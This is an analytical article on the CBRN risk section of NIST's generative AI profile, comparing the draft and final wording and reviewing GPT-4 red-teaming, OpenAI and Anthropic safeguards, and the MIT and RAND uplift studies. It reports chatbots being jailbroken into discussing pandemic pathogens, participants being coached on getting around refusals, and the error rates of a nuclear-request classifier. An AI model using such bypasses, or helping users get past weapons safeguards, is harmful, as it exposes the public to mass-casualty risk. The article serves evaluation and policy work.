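# CBRN information and capabilities as a risk category in NIST AI 600-1

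## The NIST profile and the place of CBRN in it

NIST AI 600-1 is a voluntary guide to managing the risks of generative artificial intelligence (AI), which produces new text, images, audio or other content. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency of the US Department of Commerce, published it in July 2024. Its full title is *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, and people who work with it often call it the Profile. It describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. One is "CBRN Information or Capabilities", the risk that these systems will make it easier to obtain knowledge or design help for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons and similar dangerous materials.

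Chemical weapons injure by toxicity, and biological weapons use microbes, viruses or the toxins that living things produce. Radiological weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, while nuclear weapons get their force from one. NIST's CBRN section has only four paragraphs, nearly all about chemistry and biology. They contain a forecast about malicious users, a summary of experiments, a statement about the physical difficulty of making weapons and a warning about specialized design software. NIST lists the twelve risks alphabetically, so CBRN's position at the top does not indicate its importance.

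### The framework behind the Profile

NIST publishes measurements, standards and guidance, but it does not regulate AI and cannot fine companies that ignore its advice. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 directed NIST to write a risk framework for AI, and NIST released the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023. NIST describes the framework as a voluntary resource for organizations of any size, in any sector, that design, develop, deploy or use AI systems.

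The AI RMF divides risk management into four functions. Under Govern, an organization sets its policies and assigns responsibilities. Under Map, it works out how it will use a system and what could go wrong. Under Measure, it tests for those problems, and under Manage, it acts on the results. Govern applies throughout, while an organization can apply the other three to a particular system at a particular stage of its life.

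A profile applies these functions to one setting, application or technology. Some profiles serve a single industry, but NIST calls this one "cross-sectoral" because a bank and a hospital that use the same AI model share some risks and can work from the same document. After describing the twelve risks, NIST gives a long list of suggested actions, numbered and sorted by function. The actions mainly address four topics on which a public working group advised the agency: governance, content provenance, testing before release, and incident disclosure. None of these topics is specific to weapons, so a good deal of the guidance is general risk management.

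NIST wrote the Profile in response to Executive Order 14110 on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023. The order directed the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, to develop a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI within 270 days. NIST released the final text on July 26, 2024, the 270th day. The order required NIST to produce the Profile, but the Profile is only advice for the companies that build and use AI.

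Biden's order probably also helps explain why the Profile covers CBRN. It defines "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models with potentially dangerous abilities, and the first danger the definition lists is substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make or use CBRN weapons. NIST quotes the definition in the Profile's first footnote but stops before the list of dangers.

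### Risk as likelihood and magnitude

The AI RMF, and therefore the Profile, defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how large its consequences would be. This definition is easy to apply to common harms but harder to apply to events that are very unlikely and very damaging.

Suppose a developer must rank two risks of its chatbot. The first is that customers act on false answers, which causes about $2 million in losses a year. The second is that someone uses the chatbot to carry out an attack that would not otherwise have happened, causing $100 billion in damage. One expert puts the chance of such an attack at one in a million per year, and another puts it at one in ten thousand. If the developer multiplies likelihood by magnitude, the expected loss from an attack is $100,000 a year on the lower estimate and $10 million on the higher one. The attack therefore ranks below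 false answers on the lower estimate and above them on the higher one. Experience is unlikely to settle which expert is right, because the probability of a century with no attack is about 99.99 percent on the lower estimate and 99 percent on the higher one.

In the Profile, NIST suggests that organizations may wish to allocate resources according to severity and likelihood, but it does not prescribe a formula, so multiplying the two is a choice. NIST also ties a profile to the "risk tolerance" of whoever uses it. That is sensible for most of the twelve risks, since an organization usually knows its own business best. But nearly all of the harm from a CBRN attack would fall on people outside the organization, so a developer that ranks risks by its own losses will tend to rank this one too low.

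### What researchers can measure

Nobody can estimate the likelihood of an AI-assisted attack by counting past ones, so researchers measure how much an AI system improves people's performance on the tasks that would lead to an attack. This improvement, usually called uplift, is measured against what people could do with the resources they would otherwise have, which in practice usually means the internet. In a typical study, researchers randomly assign participants to two groups and give both the same task. One group has the internet, the other has the internet and an AI system, and the difference between their results is the uplift.

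A model may answer difficult questions about pathogens and still provide no uplift if people can find the same answers just as quickly with a search engine. NIST makes the general point in a footnote on a different risk, harmful bias, where it notes that harm presumes a baseline that the AI system makes worse.

Red-teaming is another common method. Testers pose as adversaries, or otherwise probe a system in a structured way, and try to make it produce something harmful. A successful exercise shows that the system's safeguards can fail, but without a comparison group it does not show that the output would help a malicious person more than a library would.

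NIST discusses two kinds of AI system in the CBRN section: large language models (LLMs) and chemical and biological design tools, which it abbreviates as BDTs. LLMs, the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large amounts of text and write answers by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. BDTs are specialized systems that learn from scientific data and help users design molecules, proteins or genetic sequences.

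NIST is mainly concerned that LLMs could gather and explain public knowledge for people "without formal scientific training or expertise". It is concerned that design tools could extend what anyone can design, including new harmful agents. We can therefore infer little about design tools from a study that finds little uplift from a chatbot.

### The evidence rule and its exception

NIST's Profile focuses on risks with "an existing empirical evidence base at the time this profile was written" and leaves out "speculative risks that may potentially arise in more advanced, future GAI systems". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine accordingly described the document to clients as guidance on "specific known risks" in *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024).

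The CBRN section fits this description poorly. It opens with "In the future" and describes what generative AI "may enable". Near the end of the section, NIST concedes that some of these capabilities lie beyond existing tools. By contrast, NIST describes the next risk in the list, confabulation (the confident production of false content), in the present tense, as something AI systems already do.

Whether this is an inconsistency depends on what "evidence base" means. If it means evidence that the harm has occurred, or that current systems can cause it, CBRN should not have qualified in July 2024, because NIST concluded from the research it cites that LLMs gave "minimal assistance" beyond a search engine. If it means empirical research on the question, whatever the answer, CBRN qualifies, because researchers had run experiments whose results NIST could report. The second reading fits the text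 better, though it has the odd consequence that CBRN is on the list largely because of evidence that the risk was then small.

There is still good reason to include CBRN, because a strict rule would admit a rare and catastrophic risk only after someone had demonstrated it, and guidance on prevention would then come late. But the same reasoning would apply to other severe risks for which the evidence in 2024 was thin, such as the loss of human control over advanced AI systems, which is not among the twelve. NIST gives no principle for including one and omitting the other. The simplest explanation may be that the order was explicitly concerned with CBRN weapons.

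The rule also ties the document to the evidence available in mid-2024. NIST said that future revisions would add risks and actions as the technology and the evidence developed. It likewise explicitly limited the finding of minimal assistance to the models available when the studies took place.

### A risk of misuse

In footnote 5 of the Profile, NIST suggests that the twelve risks could be grouped into technical malfunction, misuse by humans, and effects on society or the environment. It based this grouping partly on an international scientific report on AI safety published by the UK government. NIST places CBRN only under misuse, while data privacy appears in all three groups.

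This classification affects testing. If the danger lies in what a malicious person does with a system, testing the system alone cannot fully measure it. The tester also has to consider who the person is, what they already know, and what else they would need. The classification gives less attention to accidents, such as a legitimate laboratory following a chatbot's bad advice and releasing something by mistake. NIST notes that some risks belong to more than one group.

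NIST also maps each risk to the AI RMF's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. A system should be safe, valid and reliable, explainable and interpretable, and able to withstand attacks and failures ("secure and resilient"). It should also protect privacy and treat people fairly, with harmful bias kept in check, and its makers should be transparent and accountable. For CBRN, NIST chose "Safe" and "Explainable and Interpretable".

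NIST's choice of "explainable and interpretable" is harder to follow than its choice of "safe," because in the AI RMF explainability and interpretability concern whether people can understand how a system works and what its outputs mean. Better understanding might help a developer find hazardous knowledge inside a model, but it would do little by itself to stop a determined user, and a clear, well-explained answer about a weapon is more dangerous than an obscure one. "Secure and resilient" seems a more natural match, since the AI RMF covers adversarial use and misuse of a model under that heading. NIST does not explain in the CBRN section why it left this characteristic out.

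### The Profile's standing in December 2026

President Donald Trump revoked President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. By then NIST had already done what the order required of it, and the revocation did not withdraw the Profile. The AI RMF was even less dependent on the order, because its mandate came from an act of Congress. In a January 2025 copy of its web page *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), NIST wrote that it had developed the Profile "in part to fulfill" the order. By June 2026 that clause was gone, but the page still presented the Profile and gave its original release date.

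NIST is revising the AI RMF. In its AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The instruction does not mention CBRN or the Profile. If NIST extended the revision to the Profile, it would more likely target three other risks that overlap with those subjects (information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts). NIST still listed the instruction among its tasks in slides from March 2026 (NIST, 2026).

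Businesses have mostly asked for continuity in NIST's AI risk management framework. In February 2026 the American Bankers Association, the Business Software Alliance and seven other associations urged the Commerce Department to preserve the framework's core structure while it prepared "targeted modifications" (*ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework*, ABA Banking Journal, 2026). The same month, a partnership under the US Treasury announced a voluntary framework of 230 controls for financial firms, organized under NIST's four functions, according to Mondaq's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*.

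In June 2026 NIST stated that version 1.0 of the framework "is being revised", and in August it still described the new version as in progress. NIST does not appear to have finished revising either document by December 2026, so the CBRN section of July 2024 remains its current text.

Some of the vocabulary around the Profile has changed. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, a recent executive order directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. NIST's general page on AI is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), though it keeps the AI RMF's old name. The new term also appears in a draft that bears more directly on CBRN, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). On November 24, 2026, NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards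 for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) asked for public comment on the draft by February 22, 2027. The draft is separate from the Profile, but it covers the kind of measurement on which the Profile's finding of "minimal assistance" depends.

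## How NIST defined the risk and what changed from draft to final text

On April 29, 2024, NIST released a draft of the Profile and asked the public to comment by June 2. The draft already listed CBRN first among its twelve risks, but called the risk "CBRN Information" and described it mainly in terms of what people could find out. In the final text, released on July 26, NIST renamed the risk "CBRN Information or Capabilities" and rewrote almost every sentence of the description.

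The table compares the main passages. A "stronger" warning is one that covers more dangers or offers less reassurance.

| Passage | April draft | Final text | Effect on the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | "CBRN Information" | "CBRN Information or Capabilities" | Stronger |
| Definition | "Lowered barriers to entry or eased access to materially nefarious information" | "Eased access to or synthesis of materially nefarious information or design capabilities" | Mostly stronger |
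| Opening forecast | "In the coming years, GAI may increasingly facilitate eased access to information" | "In the future, GAI may enable malicious actors to more easily access CBRN weapons" | Vaguer about timing, stronger about the danger |
| Example of GPT-4 red-teaming | "red teamers were able to prompt GPT-4" | Removed | Weaker |
| What LLMs can do | "do not have the capability to plan a biological weapons attack" | "minimal assistance beyond traditional search engine queries" | Stronger |
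| Effect on attacks | "may not dramatically increase the operational risk" | "do not substantially increase the operational likelihood" | Mostly weaker |
| Closing sentence | "should be carefully monitored" | "would be enhanced by monitoring" | Weaker |

### A wider definition

In the April draft, NIST defined the risk only as easier access to information, although it also warned that design tools might generate new molecular structures. The definition left out this use, the most worrying one, because nobody can look up a structure that does not exist yet. In July, NIST added "design capabilities" to the definition. It also replaced "other dangerous biological materials" with "other dangerous materials or agents", which extends the definition to hazardous chemicals and radioactive substances that are not weapons.

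In the definition, "synthesis" applies to information and design capabilities, so it means gathering scattered pieces and combining them into something usable. NIST had already used the word this way in the body of the April draft, where it wrote that chatbots could help non-experts with the "analysis or synthesis" of public information. Later in the section, NIST also uses the word in the chemist's sense of making a substance, when it discusses "physical synthesis". The new definition therefore covers a model that reveals nothing secret but combines public facts for its user, though it does not clearly cover a machine that makes the substance.

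NIST also removed "lowered barriers to entry" from the definition. The phrase applied mainly to beginners, since experts have already passed most of the barriers. Removing it fits with the phrase "design capabilities", because a design tool may help an experienced scientist more than a novice. In the discussion that follows the definition, NIST still singles out people without scientific training.

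The new opening forecast is harder to classify because its timing is vaguer but the dangers it describes are greater. The April draft used "in the coming years", which suggests a period of years, and "increasingly", which suggests that the process has begun. The July text uses "in the future", which implies neither. In April NIST expected easier access to information about hazards. In July it wrote that malicious actors might more easily obtain the weapons themselves, or the materials, tools and technologies for designing, producing and using them.

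### The claims about language models

In its April draft, NIST wrote that research indicated current LLMs could not plan a biological attack. It based this on a finding that their output about such attacks was no more sophisticated than search engine results. The finding does not support that conclusion, because a model that is no more useful than a search engine may still be able to plan an attack. In the final text, NIST claims only that the models gave "minimal assistance" beyond a search engine, which the comparison can support. The new wording also allows for a small benefit, which the draft did not.

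NIST then drew a more reassuring conclusion from this more modest claim. The draft's conclusion was about a dramatic increase, while the final text's is about a substantial one, which can be smaller. If AI assistance raised the yearly chance of an attack from 1 percent to 1.3 percent, for example, many people would call the increase substantial, but few would call it dramatic. Such an increase would be consistent with the draft but not with the final text. The change from "may not" to "do not" also makes the conclusion more reassuring, although NIST still introduces it with the word "suggesting".

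Other changes to the same sentence made it less reassuring. NIST replaced "operational risk" with "operational likelihood". Since risk also includes magnitude, the final wording leaves open whether a model could make an attack more harmful. NIST also replaced "existing LLMs" with a phrase that ties the finding to the date of the studies. It then added a sentence saying that AI's effect on chemical and biological misuse would depend on which barriers stop malicious actors and how well AI helps overcome them.

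In the April draft, NIST ended the section with a nonbinding recommendation to monitor AI systems' ability to help plan CBRN attacks and their connection to relevant data and tools. In the final text, which is also nonbinding, NIST says that monitoring both would improve assessments of the risk but doesn't recommend doing so.

### The GPT-4 red-teaming that NIST removed

The only concrete example in the April draft came from the *GPT-4 System Card*, a report on the model's tests and risks that OpenAI published with GPT-4 in March 2023. NIST wrote that red-teamers had obtained general information about CBRN weapons from the model, and that such abilities might make research easier for malicious users.

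OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022. More than 50 experts, from fields including law, chemistry and nuclear risk, tested early versions of the model, including one with minimal safety measures. OpenAI had testers examine the risks of nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons separately. They asked whether the model could supply the information that someone seeking such a weapon would need.

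The testers also put selected questions to both GPT-4 and conventional search engines. They finished their research sooner with GPT-4, in some cases by several hours, and OpenAI reported no loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that the main danger was the model's ability to produce public but hard-to-find information and present it in a form non-experts can understand. It thought individuals and non-state groups without formal scientific training were most likely to benefit.

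The model's answers were also often too vague to use, impractical, or wrong in ways that could delay or defeat a malicious user. Longer answers contained more errors, and the model repeated popular misconceptions about radioactivity. The testers could not get it to design new biochemical substances. OpenAI added that a weapon requires more than information, and that the testers had not tried to estimate how likely anyone was to use the model for this purpose.

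NIST's summary in the April draft left out the most relevant part, the comparison with search engines. Finding the same information hours sooner is a form of uplift, at least for the people who did the test. If NIST had included this result, readers would have seen that the evidence was mixed. The two findings can both be true, because the studies behind the draft's reassuring sentence concerned the quality of the models' output, while OpenAI's testers found a gain in speed.

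The evidence for the speed result is weak, however, because OpenAI does not say how many questions the testers asked, how much time they saved on average, or how it judged accuracy. OpenAI also chose testers who were specialists, with research or experience in the field. Novices, the group that both OpenAI and NIST worried about, may not save as much time, because they are slower than specialists to recognize a wrong answer and may act on it or spend hours checking it.

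Journalism from the time supports a cautious reading. In *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things*, Gaulkin (2023) interviewed one of the testers, Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Kahn had spent about ten hours with GPT-4, mostly with a version that lacked the safety measures. Her experience bears only indirectly on CBRN, because she generally tested how the model might aid disinformation, hacking and the corruption of military data. She found the step-by-step detail of its answers "a little bit novel" but not alarming, and Gaulkin noted that no one had rigorously tested its speed against other methods.

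The outside experts Gaulkin interviewed disagreed somewhat about what the exercise meant. John Burden of the University of Cambridge doubted that research was the biggest obstacle to acquiring such weapons, but worried that the model could shorten that research. Yong-Bee Lim of the Council on Strategic Risks was glad that OpenAI had stressed the other requirements, and did not think the model provided the scientific steps that come after acquiring materials. Kahn thought the testing was worthwhile mainly as an exploratory exercise.

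The GPT-4 red-teaming example was the only evidence in the April draft that extended to radiological and nuclear weapons, so removing it left the final section with none. There was a reasonable case for removing it, because the final text cites a later OpenAI study that compared people with and without access to GPT-4, which is a better way to measure uplift than expert red-teaming. But that study was about biological threats, as are the other works NIST links in the section.

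### The objection to "information"

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which studies biological threats and public health emergencies, criticized the April wording in its *Response to NIST AI 6001 RFC*, dated June 2, 2024, the last day for comments. The center argued that "CBRN Information" was both too broad and too narrow. It urged NIST to rename the category "CBRN Capabilities", to separate the four types of weapon, or to do both.

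The name was too broad because much information relates to weapons without making an attack more likely. Some bacteria, for example, are potential weapons but also cause disease naturally, and medical textbooks contain general facts about them. A company that took the draft literally might treat those facts as hazardous. The phrase "dangerous biological materials" was also too broad. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security pointed out that it could cover both a pathogen that could start a pandemic and a laboratory reagent that causes a severe allergic reaction in one person.

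The center argued that the name was too narrow because AI can contribute to harm without giving anyone new information. Its main example was robotic laboratory equipment that could make a pathogen from scratch without human help. It was also concerned about AI as a tutor, because a beginner who has read every relevant paper may still fail in the lab, and a system that guides the beginner through practical difficulties offers something closer to skill than information. The center took part of this argument from the interim version of the international AI safety report, which had listed access to hands-on expertise separately from access to information.

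To solve both problems, the center proposed a definition based on consequences. The category would cover AI capabilities that could enable "high-consequence (ie, societal-level) harms" to people, animals, plants or the environment by chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear means. Organizations have limited resources for assessing risks, so the center wanted them to start with the most severe ones. Its two priorities for biology were AI that makes it much easier to bring back dangerous viruses that are extinct or exist only in laboratories, and AI that makes it much easier to create new agents capable of starting a pandemic.

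This proposal suits biology better than the other fields. An infectious agent can spread from one victim to millions, so a threshold of harm to society as a whole makes sense. A chemical or radiological attack does not spread from person to person in the same way, and one that killed dozens of people might not meet that threshold. The center said that its expertise was in biological risks and that it was not commenting on the threat landscape for the other fields. Its definition would probably have focused attention on pandemics, which may be the right priority, but it would have covered CBRN risk less completely.

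NIST's final text addresses part of the criticism. NIST added "Capabilities" to the name but kept "Information", and the definition mentions only design capabilities. A robotic laboratory fits neither term well, though it could fall under the opening forecast, which mentions tools and technologies, or the closing remark about AI systems' access to tools. Despite the complaint about breadth, NIST widened the phrase about dangerous materials, kept "materially nefarious information", and set no minimum level of harm.

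The new name alone does not establish that NIST was following the center's advice. NIST's statement that public comments informed the Profile is about the whole document. NIST also had its own reason for the change, since the April definition did not cover the design tools that the draft discussed a few paragraphs later.

The center had further complaints about the suggested actions, which in its view relied too heavily on removing CBRN information from training data.

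### One category for four kinds of weapon

The center requested separate categories, arguing that the measures against each type of weapon are different. It wrote that biological and chemical design tools were advancing quickly, while radiological and nuclear design tools were not appearing at the same pace or scale. A company that builds a protein design tool needs guidance on that tool and has little use for advice about nuclear secrets.

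NIST kept CBRN as a single category, which has some advantages. Governments and companies already use the term, President Biden's order used it, and a cross-sectoral document with fifteen risks would be harder to use than one with twelve. Some safeguards, such as training a model to refuse requests for help with weapons, also work across all four types. The disadvantage is that evidence about one type can appear to support a conclusion about all of them.

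After the definition and the opening forecast, the final text discusses only chemical and biological threats until its last sentence, which returns to "CBRN weapons planning." Its finding of minimal assistance concerns biological attacks, but a hurried reader could easily mistake it for a finding about CBRN weapons in general. NIST's evidence rule makes the gap more awkward, because the section links to no study of radiological or nuclear risk.

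One of NIST's edits suggests that it distinguished chemical and biological information from the rest of CBRN. In April it wrote that "CBRN information is already publicly accessible", and in July it changed this to "relevant biological and chemical threat knowledge and information is often publicly accessible". This matters because governments keep secret much of the information needed to make a nuclear weapon. An AI system can help with public information mainly by finding and explaining it, and researchers can test this by comparing the system with the internet. With secret information, the worry is that a model might reveal or reconstruct it, and a researcher without a security clearance cannot tell whether an answer is correct.

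### How OpenAI separated the weapons

OpenAI began with a single category, as NIST did, and later divided it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an early version of the company's policy on severe risks, grouped chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats in one category, with four levels from low to critical. OpenAI still tested some of the threats separately. The system card for its o1 model describes how nine specialists in radiological and nuclear subjects probed a version that had not been trained to refuse dangerous requests. A senior member of OpenAI's national security team found the specialists, and the company screened them for experience in industry and government and taught them its risk thresholds. Using an unrestricted model was sensible because a refusal would have concealed what the model knew, but expert probing, like other red-teaming, does not measure uplift.

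OpenAI split CBRN capabilities into two categories when it updated its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) on April 15 of that year. Biological and chemical capabilities became a "Tracked Category", which means OpenAI measures them in every new model that might reach a threshold and requires safeguards before it releases one that does. Nuclear and radiological capabilities became a "Research Category", for which the company commits only to improving its understanding of the threat and its methods of measuring it.

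OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible path from the AI system to the harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the relevant capability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be "net new", meaning that people could not have caused it with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

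OpenAI does not say which of the criteria nuclear and radiological capabilities fail to meet. It explains that building a working nuclear weapon requires extensive, classified information as well as fissile material and specialized equipment, and concludes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. The physical requirements make a path to severe harm less plausible, but the secrecy argument concerns measurement. To the extent that OpenAI relied on that argument, it moved the risk to a lower category because it could not test it properly, rather than because testing had found little danger.

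OpenAI tests whether its models refuse dangerous requests about nuclear weapons. These tests are useful, but they don't measure how much a model could help someone who got past the refusals.

OpenAI's reasons apply much less well to radiological weapons, because making them does not require scarce fissile material. OpenAI calls radiological risks "related but distinct" and prioritizes nuclear risks because it expects those to be far more severe. That is a defensible use of limited time, but it means that radiological weapons are in the same category as nuclear ones largely because of arguments about nuclear weapons.

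OpenAI says it will build safeguards against both chemical and biological threats, which it tracks as one category, but it prioritizes biological tests and uses their results as the indicator for both. A model that was unusually good at chemistry but mediocre at biology might therefore get less attention than it should. The Johns Hopkins center's argument seems to require a separate measurement for each type of weapon, which OpenAI does not have even though it divides CBRN in two.

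### Nuclear testing behind closed doors

Anthropic let the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, red-team its Claude 3 Sonnet model. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the testing began in April 2024, the month NIST released its draft. It took place in a top secret environment, and Anthropic believed no leading AI model had been used in one before.

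After a year of this testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency had written the list so that it could be shared outside the classified setting. Anthropic used it to build a classifier, a separate AI system that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless, much as a spam filter sorts email. Because the NNSA could not disclose its secrets and Anthropic could not disclose its users' conversations, they tested the classifier on hundreds of artificial prompts.

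Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported on August 21 that the classifier was 96 percent accurate. Anthropic reported that it caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly.

The classifier made no false alarms, so all of its errors were harmful prompts that it missed. These were 5.2 percent of the harmful prompts and 3.8 percent of all prompts, so about 73 percent of the test prompts were harmful (3.8 divided by 5.2). Real users presumably ask about nuclear subjects for harmless reasons nearly all the time. The false alarm rate therefore matters a great deal in practice, but the test had relatively few harmless prompts to measure it with.

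If the test had 400 prompts, about 108 of them would have been harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless conversations would have roughly a one-in-three chance of flagging none of those 108. Over a million harmless conversations, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms.

The classifier produced false alarms when Anthropic began running it on a portion of real conversations. While nuclear issues in the Middle East were in the news, it flagged some users who were only discussing events. Anthropic corrected these errors with a second system that summarizes flagged conversations in groups. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running.

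All of these results are about recognizing dangerous requests. Anthropic reported no figures for how much Claude could help someone build a nuclear weapon, and the NNSA may well have good reasons to keep such findings secret. Outsiders know that experts studied the risk and that the work led to a new safeguard, but not how large a risk the experts found.

Anthropic's arrangement with the NNSA also supports the case for treating nuclear risk separately. A developer can hire biologists, recruit volunteers and publish a study of biological uplift, but even a leading developer needed a government agency to test its model for nuclear weapons risk and decide what the developer could be told. Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar safeguards with the NNSA. A smaller company that follows the Profile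 may have no such partner, and NIST's CBRN section contains no separate advice for such companies.

The single category has since returned in documents written to address legal requirements. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets California's law on advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice. The document lists CBRN as one risk and sets the threshold for severe harm at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, much lower than in the Preparedness Framework. A radiological attack could more plausibly reach that level. Yet OpenAI defines the two higher tiers of CBRN capability only in terms of biological and chemical threats. For nuclear and radiological threats, it repeats its explanation from 2025 and says it is still working out how the harm might happen. OpenAI (2026) stated when it released the new document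 that the Preparedness Framework, which divides CBRN into separate categories, remains the foundation of its own practice.

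## Three studies of language models that NIST relied on

In the CBRN section, NIST links to three studies of what people can do with language models. One describes a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and the other two report experiments by RAND, a nonprofit research organization, and by OpenAI. NIST also links to Sandbrink's *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), which compares the risks of language models with those of design tools.

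NIST links to the OpenAI study in section 2.1 of the Profile but leaves it out of the reference list, so readers of a printed copy could easily miss it. The only OpenAI entries in the list are the GPT-4 System Card and the GPT-4 Technical Report.

NIST's wording suggests which study supports which claim. NIST says research found "minimal assistance" with "biological threat creation and attack planning". The first phrase appears in the title of OpenAI's study, and "attack planning" is RAND's term. The link to the MIT exercise comes before the other two, so NIST probably meant it to support the preceding sentence, which says that language models could help people without scientific training make sense of public information. The distinction matters because the MIT exercise led to an alarming conclusion.

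The researchers tested models available in 2023, and later assessments were less reassuring. Fortune (2025) reported that by June 2025 OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the high-risk level of its framework. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also published by RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that models could already guide motivated users.

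### The classroom exercise at MIT

Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, asked whether chatbots could help people with no scientific training cause a pandemic. "Dual-use" describes technology people can use for good or harm. The researchers investigated this question in an MIT course called Safeguarding the Future.

The participants were students and instructors from outside the sciences with no relevant technical background, in three groups of three or four. People with graduate-level scientific training did not take part. The participants still knew more about the subject than most people because they had already heard experts discuss biological risks.

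Each group had one hour and a single computer for using the chatbots. It could ask GPT-4 up to 25 questions, and it could also use GPT-3.5, Microsoft's Bing, Google's Bard and several other models, including the open-source FreedomGPT. Students could also search the web on their own devices. At the end of the hour, each group reported what it had found and how hard it had been to get answers. The paper is based on these reports.

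The chatbots suggested four viruses as possible causes of a pandemic. Two came up in all three groups, and the other two in one group each. The chatbots also explained in general terms how scientists produce such viruses, pointed to published methods, and advised on obtaining materials and on what someone without laboratory skills might do.

The chatbots gave most of these answers without first refusing. Two groups met occasional refusals and got past them with well-known "jailbreaks", which are ways of wording a request so that a model answers despite its restrictions. The third group met no refusals. Soice and colleagues concluded that the usual method of training chatbots to refuse, in which people rate the model's answers, was not an adequate safeguard.

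They also made the much bigger claim that language models would make agents capable of causing a pandemic widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training, as soon as scientists credibly identified those agents. The exercise cannot support this, because nobody tried any laboratory work and the students ran out of time before they could ask a chatbot to guide them through a procedure. The researchers thought such guidance was hardly necessary because the published instructions were already detailed. That may be true for a trained virologist, but they did not test whether it is true for a beginner.

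Elsewhere the paper is more cautious. It says that chatbots could not yet show a non-expert how to cause a pandemic reliably, and certainly not within an hour. The main reason it gives is gaps in public knowledge about which agents would work, not any weakness in the models. According to the paper, one of the four viruses would certainly cause a pandemic if released, but non-scientists could not make it, and the other three would probably not cause one even if released. The models did make at least one important mistake, overlooking a technical requirement that makes one of the viruses even harder to produce.

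The results cannot show uplift because every group had the chatbots and there was no internet-only group for comparison. If a fourth group had used only a search engine and found the same viruses and papers in 90 minutes, the chatbots would have saved half an hour. If that group had found almost nothing, the chatbots would have made a very large difference. The paper's results are compatible with either outcome. The students could also search the web, so some of what they learned may not have come from a chatbot.

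No one scored the groups' work. The researchers compared the chatbots' suggestions with what an expert would have chosen, and they describe no scale or independent graders. They acknowledged this, calling the study a "qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments". They had no detailed records of the conversations and did not repeat prompts to see whether the answers stayed the same. They published anyway because they found the results worrying enough to justify quick action, such as outside testing of models before release and universal screening of DNA orders.

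The exercise does show that in mid-2023 popular chatbots would discuss this subject with beginners, and that their refusals were easy to avoid.

### RAND's attack-planning experiment

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest asked whether a group planning a biological attack would produce a more workable plan with a language model and the internet than with the internet alone. The MIT exercise lacked this comparison. RAND announced the results in a newsletter of January 25, 2024, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?*

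Forty-five researchers played the attackers, 27 from RAND and 18 from Gryphon Scientific, a firm with biosecurity specialists. They worked in 15 teams of three, called cells. The main experiment used twelve "red cells", and the other three cells had unusual mixtures of expertise.

Each of the study's four scenarios set out the attacker's aims, the location, the target population and the available resources. The attackers were a doomsday cult that wanted a global catastrophe, a domestic terrorist group that wanted attention for its cause, a terrorist faction trying to destabilize a region, and a private military company trying to create favorable conditions for another country's conventional war. For each scenario, the researchers randomly assigned one red cell to use only the internet, one to use the internet and a model called LLM A, and one to use the internet and a model called LLM B.

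Each cell had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the task, so a single plan could take 240 hours. The researchers recommended that a cell include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone with experience of language models. Not all participants were bioterrorism specialists. They could use only English-language sources, excluding printed material and the dark web. All cells received a two-page guide to AI assistants, which included advice on getting around refusals.

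Mouton and colleagues did not name the two models, saying only that they were available in the summer of 2023. They explained that they were interested in language models in general and did not want to create misconceptions about a particular product. Walsh (2024), discussing the study's limitations in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, also described both chatbots as unspecified. Readers therefore cannot tell whether either was GPT-4, the model that OpenAI tested.

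#### How the judges scored the plans

Eight experts judged the written plans. Four assessed biological feasibility, meaning whether the science would work, and four assessed operational feasibility, meaning whether the attackers could carry out the rest of the plan. Both groups used a scale from 1 to 9, where 1 to 3 meant "untenable", 4 to 6 meant "problematic", and 7 to 9 meant "satisfactory".

The expert judges first scored the plans individually and then met for two days. For each plan, the judge who had given the lowest score explained that score, and then the judge who had given the highest did the same. The others added anything those two had missed, and then all the judges submitted final scores. This is a version of the Delphi method, in which experts revise their answers after hearing the reasons for other experts' answers.

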